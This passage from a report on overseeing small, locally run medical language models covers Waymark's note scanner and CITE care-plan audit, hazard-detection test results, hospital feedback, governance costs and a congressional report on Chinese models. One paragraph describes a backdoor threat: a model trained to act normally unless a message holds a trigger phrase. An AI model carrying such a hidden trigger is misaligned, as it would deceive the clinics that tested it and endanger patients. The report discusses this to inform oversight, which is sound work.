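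A small organization can't run a trial of that size alone, but it can first ask patients what they did the last time they had no one to consult. It can also have clinicians compare the model's answers with the prewritten messages, without knowing which is which. Until the model does better in that comparison, it is safer offline to have the model choose among Hausa replies that a clinician has already approved, with a fixed instruction to seek care whenever a message mentions a danger sign.

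## Waymark's note scanner and care-plan audit

Tests before launch cannot reveal every problem that arises once staff and patients depend on a service. Waymark, the Medicaid care-management group behind the test of Qwen and Steerling, has described two checks on care already under way. Its "AI oracle" scans the notes that field workers write about patients. CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence) audits care plans written by an AI model.

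Waymark has a financial reason to catch problems early. According to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a study of its work in Seattle, health plans share with Waymark the money they save when patients have fewer emergency visits and hospital stays. Those savings pay for the community health workers, pharmacists and other staff. Missing a danger sign can therefore cost Waymark money as well as harm a patient, but the hours pharmacists spend on false alarms can also cost it money.

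### What the AI oracle reads

Waymark's field teams write thousands of notes a day, far more than supervisors can read. The journal NEJM Catalyst published a case study of the AI oracle on February 11, 2026. The details here are second-hand, from AcademicJobs' *Waymark's AI Oracle Ushers in Proactive Population Health Era*, a careers site's summary of the paper:

1. The system scans new notes together with pharmacy data, hospital admission and discharge records, and scores that show whether a patient's risk is rising.

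2. It looks for urgent red flags, such as a patient who has stopped taking medication or has a housing crisis, and for missed preventive care, such as an overdue screening.

3. It alerts the care team in real time through the team's usual messaging software.

4. Once a month, it sends the team a report on what went well.

Waymark first ran the oracle silently to see how it performed. Clinical leaders then revised its prompts. Within 12 weeks, the share of safety alerts that were correct and worth acting on rose from 68% of 147 alerts to over 95% of 203:

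False alarms before: 147 × 32% = 47

False alarms after: 203 × 5% = about 10

AcademicJobs calls this share the "true-positive rate", a term that usually means sensitivity. Here it describes only the alerts the oracle raised, and the summary doesn't include a count of the red flags it missed. Revising a prompt to remove false alarms can also remove true ones. In a later Waymark test on 2,000 patient messages, one combination of two models raised five flags, three of them correct, and missed 162 of the 165 hazards.

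As with Jacaranda's service, reading a random sample of unflagged items would be a slow way to find what the oracle missed. The oracle already receives hospital records, so Waymark could instead start with patients who had an unexpected hospital stay and read what the field team wrote in the week before it.

The oracle can also miss a danger because nobody wrote it down. Basu (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Contraindication Detection in Clinical Pharmacy Notes*, ran 63 drug-safety rules over notes from a Medicaid care-management program in Washington and Virginia. The rules found a drug that conflicted with a patient's condition in 7% of pharmacists' medication reviews, but in only 0.3% of community health workers' notes and none of the 1,500 notes by care coordinators. The lower rates don't necessarily mean that patients were safer, because these staff seldom name both a drug and a condition in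 the same note, and the rules need both. The oracle's pharmacy data may fill part of this gap.

The AI oracle is in live use, but AcademicJobs does not name the model behind it, so it is unknown whether the model is small, open-weight or locally run.

### 729 alerts for every 1,000 messages

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) show how many alerts a check may need to raise to catch most hazards. They tested 13 systems on 2,000 stored text messages from Medicaid patients in three states. Three physicians reviewed every message and found 165 hazards (8%). The systems included three leading cloud models, simpler text classifiers and parts of Waymark's deployed decision-support system, but no small language model.

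| System | Hazards caught (of 165) | Messages flagged (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymark's controller, tuned for reward | 154 | 1,828 |
| Word-frequency classifier, adjusted threshold | 141 | 1,458 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 286 |
| Waymark's controller, tuned for sensitivity | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 13 |

No system, alone or combined with others, reached both 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the level the researchers had set for sorting messages without a physician. Waymark's controller chooses an action by weighing the harm of a missed hazard against the harm of a false alarm. The version tuned for high sensitivity caught only four hazards, so a threshold that looks cautious during development can catch few hazards in use.

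The researchers count the word-frequency classifier as a success, provided that a clinician reads everything it flags. It caught 85.5% of hazards, above one of their targets. But it did so by flagging nearly three quarters of all messages:

Hazards in 1,000 messages: 82.5

Hazards among the 729 flagged: 70.5

Hazards expected in 729 messages picked at random: 82.5 × 72.9% = 60

A nurse who followed the classifier would find about ten more hazards than a nurse who read the same number of messages at random. The 271 messages the classifier cleared would still contain 12 hazards. It would probably do somewhat worse on new messages, because the researchers picked the threshold using the same messages they tested it on.

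The cloud models did much better on 41 scenarios written by physicians. With labelled examples in the prompt, Claude and GPT-5.5 caught every hazard in those scenarios. On the real messages, the same examples lowered Claude's sensitivity from 30% to 22% and GPT-5.5's from 32% to 26%. The patients wrote more simply and used far more slang than the physicians did. An organization that tests an alert system on invented cases could badly misjudge both how many hazards it catches and how many alerts its staff will receive.

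### How CITE checks a care plan

CITE has the narrower task of checking finished care plans, which list what should happen next for a patient, such as which drugs to take and which tests to order. It compares a plan's recommendation with the patient's facts and a stored collection of medical texts. If an AI model drafts a plan that includes amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, CITE shows the clinician a warning with a word-for-word quotation and its source, and the clinician decides what to do.

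UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)*, the university's page for the trial, lists five kinds of hazard that CITE flags:

- a drug that is unsafe given the patient's diagnosis or laboratory results
- a conflict between a drug and an allergy
- a high-risk medication that the plan has dropped
- a missing treatment that guidelines recommend for the patient's condition
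- a number in the plan that the evidence contradicts

The collection of texts stays fixed during the trial, and each version has a label, so researchers can trace a flag to the exact passage behind it. In routine use, someone would have to update the collection, or CITE would miss drug warnings issued after the last version.

CITE also covers only hazards that can be checked against a written source. It could flag a wrong insulin dose, but probably not insulin for a patient who has no refrigerator. A community health worker who has visited the home is more likely to know that.

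### A trial too small to show fewer hazards

Waymark, which is sponsoring the trial, plans to enrol 240 adult Medicaid patients and randomly assign them to three equal groups. In one group, clinicians work without AI. In another, a model drafts the care plan, with safety instructions in its prompt. The third gets the same kind of draft plus CITE's flags. UCSF does not name the model that writes the plans or say where it runs.

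The trial has two main outcomes. One is CITE's sensitivity and specificity, measured against the judgement of clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in. The other is alert burden (the number of flags per encounter), together with how often clinicians accept the flags. The researchers will also report how many hazards remain in each group, but they say the trial is too small to show whether CITE reduces them.

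An example with invented rates shows why. Suppose 10% of plans without CITE contain a serious hazard, and CITE cuts that to 5%:

Without CITE: 80 × 10% = 8 patients

With CITE: 80 × 5% = 4 patients

Chance could easily produce a difference of four patients. A trial of this size would detect such an effect only about one time in five, and a reliable test would need about 430 patients in each group.

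The sensitivity estimate could have the same problem, because its precision depends on how many hazards there are to find. UCSF's page says 240 patients are enough to measure the main outcomes because those outcomes don't depend on a rare difference between groups. But if the 80 patients in the CITE group had eight hazards between them and CITE caught all eight, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 63%. The estimate would be more precise if each patient had several encounters, or if the researchers also ran CITE unseen on the plans in the other AI group. Specificity and alert burden should be much easier to measure, because every harmless plan adds information.

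Patients can join the trial only if their clinical notes are in English. A Spanish-speaking patient whose clinician writes in English could take part, but the trial won't show whether CITE works on notes that a bilingual worker writes in Spanish. It may also reveal little about translation mistakes. For example, CITE can't check an allergy that a patient mentions in Spanish if it never reaches the English note.

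The trial does not appear to have started. Tundra Space's *CITE* (2026), a trial directory, lists a planned start of September 2026 and completion a year later, in a record last updated on July 22. DataLookout's *Waymark Clinical Trial Pipeline* (2026) still listed the trial as not yet recruiting on August 16, and UCSF's page lists it as not yet accepting patients.

### Thirty flags in one encounter

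Waymark had already completed a trial of a different check, which compared care with generic rules. The rules raised about 30 or more flags per encounter, and the trial showed no benefit. UCSF describes that check as uninformative and presents CITE as a more patient-specific replacement.

Generic rules produce so many flags because a drug or a diagnosis triggers them regardless of what else is in the record. For example, a rule that everyone taking metformin, a common diabetes drug, needs a kidney test would flag even a patient who had the test last week. Each flag may be medically correct without giving the clinician any new information.

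The time adds up quickly. If a clinician spent 20 seconds on each flag:

One encounter: 30 × 20 seconds = 10 minutes

A day with 16 encounters: 160 minutes

Few clinicians in a busy clinic have nearly three extra hours a day, so most would skim the flags or close them unread. If one encounter in ten involved a real hazard, they would see about 300 flags for each one that mattered. After dismissing hundreds of useless warnings, a clinician is likely to dismiss the important one too. A check can therefore have perfect sensitivity and still prevent no harm. It may even cause harm if a manager relaxes other precautions because of it.

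The earlier trial may have been ANCHOR, although the CITE record doesn't name it. According to Clinical Trials Finder's *ANCHOR Validation Trial in High-Risk Multidisciplinary Care*, Waymark planned to enrol 240 patients and check plans written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google cloud model, against a library of 3,206 clinical rules. The match is uncertain because ClinicalTrialsFind's page of the same title (2026) gives a planned completion date of November 30, 2026, while the CITE record from July describes the earlier trial as complete. But ANCHOR was no longer among Waymark's active trials in August, so it may have ended early.

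If ANCHOR was the earlier trial, its null result provides little evidence about whether the rules prevented harm, because its registration also included a warning that the trial was too small to settle that. The number of flags is the more useful finding, and a clinic could discover the same problem in an afternoon by running a rule set on 20 old care plans.

### Could a small model do the audit?

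A group that wants to keep patient records on its own machines might try a similar audit with a small open-weight model. *MedGuardBench* tested models on this kind of task by giving them a patient profile and a prescription and asking whether the prescription was safe for that patient. Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 64.5% of safe prescriptions, and Qwen3-8B flagged 47.7%.

The researchers then trained the models to write out how each part of the profile affected the prescription before giving a verdict. False alarms fell to 13.1% for Llama and 9.7% for Qwen, and both caught at least 96% of unsafe prescriptions. At the Llama rates, a patient with eight safe prescriptions would generate the following number of false flags:

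Before training: 8 × 64.5% = about 5

After training: 8 × 13.1% = about 1

One false flag per patient is manageable. But Claude wrote the scenarios from drug reference pages, and about half of the safe ones were designed to look risky, so the rates at a clinic could be higher or lower. A clinic would need to count flags on its own records before showing any to staff.

### Falling feedback at a Brussels hospital

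Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the Brussels hospital whose 235-billion-parameter model came up earlier, found that staff report little once a model becomes routine. Many organizations plan to rely on staff reports of mistakes to monitor their models. The hospital's model is open-weight, locally run and in live use, but far from small. It runs on a $400,000 server that the hospital also uses for other projects. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) estimate in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that a lighter model for similar work could run on hardware costing less than $50,000, which would still be a large expense for many community clinics.

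Clinicians at the hospital could rate any answer on screen, choose a reason such as "omission" or "hallucination", and add a comment. The project team reviewed this feedback at monthly meetings.

| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Five months |
| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 staff |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |

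The pilot physicians were volunteers who knew the team was watching, so they were probably more interested in giving feedback. Griot and colleagues also point to time pressure, the extra clicks and the fact that rating an answer was optional. Users who got an adequate answer had little reason to give feedback.

The fall in the rating rate therefore doesn't show that the model improved. Staff sent about 20,000 messages during routine use. If 5% of the answers had contained a significant error, there would have been about 1,000 such answers, and the 100 negative ratings could have covered at most a tenth of them.

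The errors that staff report are also a biased sample, and the most dangerous omissions may be reported least. Anyone can see that an answer is in Spanish or hasn't arrived after three minutes, and pilot users reported both. A physician can notice that a summary leaves out a course of chemotherapy only by already knowing about it or by checking the record, and the people who rely on the model most are the least likely to check.

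A small organization would get even less feedback. Five staff who each received ten answers a day would see about 1,000 a month. At the hospital's rate, they would submit fewer than ten ratings, perhaps five of them negative. A drop from five negative ratings to three could mean that the model improved, that staff were too busy to rate answers, or that a colleague who often gave negative ratings was on leave.

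Griot and colleagues suggest reading a random sample of conversations and using another model to look for unsafe answers. The random sample is the better place to start because an automated checker must itself be checked, as with Jacaranda's auditor. At three minutes per answer, a nurse could read 20 answers a week in an hour, or 260 in three months. If 13 of those contained errors, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%, a far more useful figure than a count of complaints.

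Organizations can also collect responses as part of ordinary work. CITE's trial will count how often clinicians accept its flags, which gives the researchers information even when nobody volunteers a comment. A tired clinician may dismiss a correct warning, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how accurate the flags are, and the trial has other clinicians judge the hazards separately. A clinic could similarly ask a colleague to review ten dismissed flags each month without seeing the original decision.

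## Oversight guidance for organizations with few staff

Checks like Waymark's need people to run them. Most guidance on overseeing medical AI was written for large health systems, according to CHCANYS's *AI Governance & Organizational Readiness* (2026), a training session for New York health centers. The best-known American example is Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from September 2025. Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is a membership group that includes health systems and AI companies. Their guidance is voluntary and covers seven areas: governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias, and training.

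In May 2026, CHAI (2026) added eight playbooks with examples and tools. Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification is for hospitals and health systems and covers an organization's procedures, not its AI products. A certified organization could still run a model that misses emergencies.

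### The work at a ten-clinic health center

The table lists the main duties in the guidance and who might do them at a health center with ten clinics that runs one local model to sort patients' messages. The hours and job titles are assumptions. The center has two IT workers, about the national median.

| When | Duty | Who could do it | Hours in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Write an AI policy and name a person to lead | Medical director, compliance officer | 40 |
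| Before launch | Set rules for patient data and tell patients about the tool | Compliance officer | 20 |
| Before launch | Encrypt data, limit access and plan for a breach | IT staff | 40 |
| Before launch | Test the model on 1,000 of the center's own messages | Two nurses, one IT worker | 60 |
| Before launch | Check the results for bias | Quality manager with outside help | 20 |
| Before launch | Train 50 staff for an hour each | Nurse supervisor | 50 |
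| After launch | Read a sample of the output every week | Nurse | 52 |
| After launch | Repeat the test and bias check once | Same staff as before launch | 80 |
| After launch | Investigate errors and report them to an outside safety body | Quality manager | 40 |
| After launch | Update the board four times | Medical director | 16 |

The total is 418 hours, about a fifth of a full-time job. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $25,000, or 6% of an average center's yearly surplus. Many centers could pay for that time now, although Ku, Krips and colleagues (2025) expect recent policy changes to worsen their finances. A second tool could use the same policy but would need its own tests and training.

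The bias check is the hardest item to staff. CHCANYS recommends quarterly reviews by race, language, insurance and location. Suppose the center receives 3,000 messages a quarter, 6% of them urgent, and a tenth of its patients speak Haitian Creole:

Urgent messages: 3,000 × 6% = 180

Urgent messages from Haitian Creole speakers: 180 × 10% = 18

If the model caught 14 of those 18, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. Nurses would also have to label all 3,000 messages to find the 18, which would take 50 hours a quarter at one minute each. A yearly check that deliberately includes more messages from smaller language groups would be more informative for the same effort.

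Giving one person several roles can also weaken the checks. CHCANYS describes an administrator who installs the tools and an ethics officer who checks them for fairness, and says one person may hold several roles in a smaller organization. If the same IT worker chooses, installs and evaluates the model, nobody independent checks it for faults. In an organization with ten clinics, a nurse from a clinic that doesn't yet use the tool could do the weekly reading.

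Joint Commission and CHAI recommend an "AI dashboard", but for one model, a spreadsheet with the weekly error count would be enough. They also advise organizations to use their existing quality and safety teams where possible. An AI policy can begin with a list of permitted tools. Indian Health Service's *Operationalizing AI in Community Health Centers* describes one health center that adopted a formal policy early on that separated approved AI from consumer products.

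### When there is no vendor to ask

Much of the guidance assumes that a vendor supplies the model. Joint Commission and CHAI tell organizations to ask how the developer tested the tool, how it checked for bias and whether it will test the tool on patients like theirs, and suggest that a contract can assign some monitoring to the vendor. A center that downloads Llama or Qwen can read the developer's published documents, but nobody has agreed to answer its questions or watch for faults. But the center can test an open-weight model without a vendor's permission. This is useful because health centers have little bargaining power with vendors, as CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) points out.

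That freedom does little to lower a model's rating in CHAI's risk tool. The tool rates a model as high risk on "data transparency" if the organization has no access to the training data or details about it, and as medium risk if the organization has partial access. Most developers of open-weight models publish the parameters and a general description of the training data, but not the data itself, so these models would probably rate as medium or high risk, much like a cloud model the center can't inspect at all.

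The tool's rating for human review is more useful. It rates a model as low risk if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and high risk if no one does. If nurses read flagged messages first and leave the rest for later, nobody has reviewed the decision to let the other messages wait. A center that calls this arrangement "human in the loop" because nurses read the flags would be rating it too favorably.

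### What surveys show about capacity

Many hospitals skip these checks too. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cite a national survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of readmission. The original study is *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, which Nong and colleagues published in January 2025 using survey data from 2023. Of the hospitals that used such models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias:

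Share of all hospitals that used a model and checked it for bias: 65% × 44% = 29%

Larger and more profitable hospitals did these checks more often. Rates may have risen since then. Another study that Conteh and colleagues cite found that in 2024, 57% of hospitals using AI checked for bias and 58% monitored their models after launch.

Those surveys mostly concern predictive models, while hospitals have moved quickly to generative AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI in 2024. Independent hospitals and those with many Medicaid patients were more likely to have no plans to use it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 77% of hospitals used it by 2025, though the two surveys may have defined use differently.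 Record-keeping may not have kept up with adoption, since *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days.

No survey appears to have measured how many federally funded health centers check their models for bias. The closest figure is the 32% that told Hurlbert and Flowers in 2024 that they had the resources to evaluate such models. A chart in CHCANYS's training, taken from a 2025 national survey of AI in health centers, gives 38 for note-taking tools, 5 for patient access and triage tools, and 1 for behavioral health, care management and social care tools. It is unclear from the chart whether these are percentages or numbers of centers, but they fit the other evidence that few centers use AI to sort patients. Healthcare Dive reported in August 2025 that CHAI and NACHC, the health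 centers' national association, would run a new survey of the centers. They do not appear to have published the results.

### Shared help

A center doesn't have to do all of this work alone. These are the main programs it could turn to:

- NACHC runs workshops, peer learning groups and technical assistance for health center staff and boards, and NACHC's *AI Integration in Health Center Operations and Governance Offerings* (2025) describes how it has added AI to them. Its partnership with CHAI includes research to validate AI tools in safety-net settings. According to Fierce Healthcare, CHAI has also discussed discounts for safety-net clinics with its member companies.
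- The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of health systems and universities that began at Duke University, publishes free guides to choosing, testing and monitoring AI. CHCANYS lists it as a resource for health centers.
- Minnesota's AI hub, MN-AIR, does research and plans a website with best practices and training materials. Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *MN-AIR (Minnesota AI and Informatics Resource) Hub*, describe a session in September 2025 with ten leaders from six health systems. The leaders said that vendors often gave them too little information to judge a tool, and they asked for practical guidelines, staff education and dashboards.

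None of these programs appears to offer help specifically with open-weight models. Most of their advice on policy, privacy and training would still apply, but a center would have to look elsewhere for help with quantization, fine-tuning or securing a model server. The programs mainly provide advice, but a center also needs people to label messages and analyze the results, as the table above shows.

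CHAI advises health centers to explore shared services with their peers, and open-weight models suit this because every center can run the same file. If 20 centers split the nearly 1,700 messages needed for a test with 100 real hazards, each would label 85. That would take two nurses less than an hour and a half each. The centers could run the model on their own machines and share only the counts, so no patient's message would leave its center. They would still need to look at each center's results separately.

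### What peer specialists and service users want

Patients and frontline staff may also worry about problems that these checks would miss. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops at a New Jersey nonprofit with 10 service users and 16 peer specialists, who support people with mental illness or addiction and have had similar experiences themselves. The researchers used comic strips to show how a language model might recommend wellness activities, local services and benefits. The tool was not in live use, and the study does not specify a model, so it's unknown whether the tool would be small, open-weight or locally run.

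Some participants suggested that peer specialists use the model only to prepare for a session or follow up afterwards, so that they wouldn't be typing while someone was talking to them. Participants also wanted service users to decide whether to use the tool and what it could store. This goes further than the Joint Commission guidance, which recommends telling patients about AI "when appropriate" and getting consent "where and when relevant".

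Many of the participants' worries concerned advice that is medically reasonable but useless to the patient. A model might recommend a service in a town with no bus connection, or a gym membership to someone who can't afford food. An accuracy test on written cases would probably not catch such advice. Participants asked for a local list of services that managers update regularly, with a record of who entered each item. In its weekly review, a center could also check whether the patient can get to the recommended service and afford it.

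One peer specialist warned that some chat systems automatically call the police when a user seems at risk, which can put the person in danger. The specialist preferred to ask first whether the person is safe, and pointed to mobile crisis teams that include a peer and a clinician. An organization building a mental health escalation path should therefore decide who responds as well as how fast.

Some of these wishes conflict with monitoring, because auditors need stored conversations to find mistakes. One service user was comfortable with short-term storage but thought more than a year was too long, and another wanted only their own center or peer specialist to see the information. Keeping logs for three or six months and removing names before an outside reviewer reads them might satisfy both service users and auditors, but the center should ask its own patients.

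The study is small, and the participants were reacting to comics, so their views might change after using a real tool. It is still good evidence of what to ask before buying or building a tool. Participants also wanted peer specialists and service users to help test the model before and after launch. Health centers can start with their governing boards, where patients already hold a majority.

### The FairCare proposal

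Voluntary guidance has no effect on an organization that ignores it. Yang (2026), in *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes duties that states could enforce through their contracts with Medicaid insurers. It has two main parts:

1. Before using AI for a high-impact decision, an insurer, subcontractor or vendor would publish a statement that describes the system, its training population, its known limits and its results for different groups of patients. The state would review the statement and invite public comments. The organization would file again every year.

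2. Independent audit teams of nurses, data scientists, legal experts and a patient advocate or community health worker would examine real cases and publish a scorecard. A system rated "needs improvement" would require a correction plan within 60 days, and the state could suspend one that failed.

Patients could also appeal a decision that AI had influenced to an independent clinician, who would have to rule within 15 business days.

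Yang mainly targets insurers that use algorithms to deny care, but the high-impact uses include triage and deciding who gets care coordination first, so the duties could cover a care-management group that works for a Medicaid plan, as Waymark does. It is less clear whether they would apply to a health center that sorts its own patients' messages.

Yang estimates that an audit team would cost $500,000 to $750,000 a year, or about 40 cents per Medicaid member. That excludes the time organizations would spend on their statements. Suppose a statement takes 120 hours at $60 an hour, or $7,200:

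Insurer with 1 million members: $7,200 ÷ 1,000,000 = less than 1 cent each

Care-management group with 5,000 patients: $7,200 ÷ 5,000 = $1.44 each

A group might also be unable to describe the population behind an open-weight model's training data, because the developer may not have published that information. States could instead accept a test on local Medicaid patients, which would give them better evidence about the model's safety.

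### How much oversight is proportionate

The case for lighter duties is that fixed costs fall hardest on small organizations. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) acknowledges that the oversight it proposes could create unequal compliance burdens and too much paperwork. A center that can't meet the requirements may give up a useful tool, or its staff may turn to consumer chatbots that nobody monitors. The Joint Commission and CHAI similarly favor keeping the reporting of AI safety events voluntary because a heavy regulatory burden could limit innovation.

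CHCANYS's trainers make the opposite case, arguing that using AI without oversight is riskier for health centers than for any other type of health system because their patients have the fewest alternatives. A patient at a large hospital who gets a bad answer may be able to call another doctor. Lighter duties for small organizations would give the least protection to the patients who are least able to recover from a mistake.

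The second argument is stronger for tools that can delay or change care. Joint Commission and CHAI say monitoring should be "scaled to your setting", and they ask how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong. Neither question depends on the number of staff, so a small center that took the advice as permission to do less would be misreading it. Small centers still need to test these tools, and their size is a reason for states and associations to pay for shared testing.

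The consequences of going without a tool also matter. If a center can't afford to test a message-sorting model, its nurses can keep reading messages in the order they arrive. Until the center can pay for the test and the weekly sample, it could limit AI to drafts and notes that a clinician reads before anyone uses them.

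## The congressional report on Chinese models and dependence on suppliers

A federal decision may force a health center to replace a model it has already tested and approved. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that could lead to such a decision (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months examining why American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese open-weight models.

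The chairs make 12 recommendations. One is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Nobody has to follow the recommendations unless Congress or an agency acts.

### The security reasons

The chairs compare Chinese models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

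The congressional report also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For example, a developer could train a model to act normally unless a message contains a certain phrase. A clinic that tested the model on 1,000 ordinary messages would almost certainly not find the phrase. This is hard to rule out for a model from any country, because most developers don't publish their training data.

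Some of the other reasons have little to do with which model a clinic runs. The chairs cite an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. They also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Criminals can use such models against a clinic whether it runs Qwen, Llama or no model at all.

The chairs' last concern is dependence, because they argue that Beijing subsidizes cheap models to win users who will then find it hard to switch. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in June. A clinic is not a large commercial user, and nobody can withdraw a file it has already downloaded, so the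 risk for a clinic is mainly that future releases may be restricted.

### Objections to restricting the models

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members have a commercial interest in cheap models, but the chairs also acknowledge that companies may choose Chinese models for their capability, lower cost and greater customization (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*).

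CareChronicle's *Full AI Communism* (2026), a health newsletter published before the House report, argues that medical oversight requires stability, and that open weights let a health care provider keep running the model it tested and approved. It also suggests that restrictions would protect a few American companies from cheaper competitors.

The stability argument is sound, but it applies to all open-weight models, not just Chinese ones. The chairs want more American open-weight models. They asked the president to give US developers access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The article lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as existing options.

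How much a clinic would lose under a ban on Chinese models depends on the task. Google's Gemma 2 9B did slightly better than Qwen2.5 7B in Marimuthu and colleagues' triage test, but Qwen3-8B did better than Llama 3.1 8B at checking prescriptions in *MedGuardBench*. None of the live services described so far is known to run on a Chinese model, so a ban would mostly limit what organizations could try next.

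### Would the terms reach a health center?

A bar on federal contract work would probably not cover most of what health centers do, because they get federal grants. Under federal law, the government uses contracts to buy things for its own use and grants to support work for the public. Care-management groups such as Waymark work for Medicaid plans, which have contracts with states, so their work is not federal contract work in the usual sense, even though federal money pays for more than half of Medicaid.

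The wording on critical infrastructure could apply more widely, because the US government counts health care as one of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. But the Homeland Security Committee's press release, listed by Targeted News Service, refers to "high-risk" critical infrastructure. A law would have to define that term, and a definition that covered hospital emergency systems might not cover a clinic's message queue.

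Congress could also extend a ban to grants, as it did with Huawei and ZTE. Its 2018 restrictions apply to contractors and also bar grant recipients from spending federal grant money on the two companies' equipment. A similar rule for AI would affect health centers directly.

A narrower order is already in force. The Department of Homeland Security has told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, though agencies can request exceptions. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) lists data protection and the risk of malware among the department's reasons. The order does not affect private computers, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to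 eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026). It would therefore not apply to a typical health center, but it probably applies to clinics that the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, runs itself.

Any wider rule would also have to define "Chinese model". The DeepSeek-R1 7B that Marimuthu and colleagues tested is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. DeepSeek made an 8-billion-parameter version in the same way from Meta's Llama. That version would count as American if the rule went by the original developer, but as Chinese if it went by the latest one.

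The Trump administration is considering a lighter measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that it was unclear in November whether the idea had much support. The House chairs also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. Such a list could help health centers more than a ban would, since two thirds of them told Hurlbert and Flowers that vendors don't give them the information they need.

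### What a downloaded model still depends on

An organization that downloads a model can decide when to change versions, pays no fee per message and can keep patients' messages on its own machines. But it still depends on suppliers. A graphics card can fail, and an old one may not support a new model's number format, as the Lausanne researchers found. If the organization rents a server, the hosting company can raise the price.

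The record vendor may have the most control. Certified record systems in the United States must offer a standard way for other software to read patient data, but vendors have more say over what that software can write back. A center might replace its model in a day and still wait months for permission to add the model's flags to the patient's chart.

The organization also depends on the model's maker for improvements. A model trained in 2024 has no information about a drug approved in 2026 unless someone adds it through the prompt, a document search or fine-tuning. The maker's next small model may also come from a different family. Meta's current open-weight offering is Muse Glimmer, so a group that built its service on Llama can't count on a close successor.

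### Health terms in four licences

Licences also limit what an organization may do with a downloaded model. They can differ between versions of the same model, so the table covers the versions used in the cases above.

| Model | Licence | Terms that affect health uses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | None specific to health |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's community licence and acceptable use policy | No unlicensed medical practice, and no use of health information without the consent the law requires |
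| Gemma 2 and 3 | Google's Gemma terms and prohibited use policy | No unlicensed medical practice, and no automated decisions in health care that affect people's rights or well-being |
| MedGemma | Google's terms for its health models | The user must get any regulatory authorization that clinical use requires |

MedGemma, the model with the most medical training, also comes with the strongest warning against using its answers in care. Google states in the documentation that developers should validate and adapt the model for their own use, and that its output is not meant to directly inform diagnosis, treatment or patient management.

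The Gemma terms restrict automated decisions that affect people's well-being. This arguably covers triage if Gemma 3 sorts patients' messages and nobody reads the ones it ranks as routine. Having a nurse promptly read every message would make a breach of the terms less likely and the service safer. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has no such restriction, but leaving messages unread would be just as risky for patients.

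Licence details are easy to miss. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 is free for almost any use, but the licence for the 3-billion version allows only research and evaluation, so even a nonprofit clinic would need Alibaba's permission to use it with patients. Meta requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3.1 to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name, but HelpMum's Vax-Llama has it at the end.

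All three developers supply their models "as is" and disclaim liability as far as the law allows. The organization can't expect the developer to fix a fault or pay for harm to a patient.

### A forced change of base model

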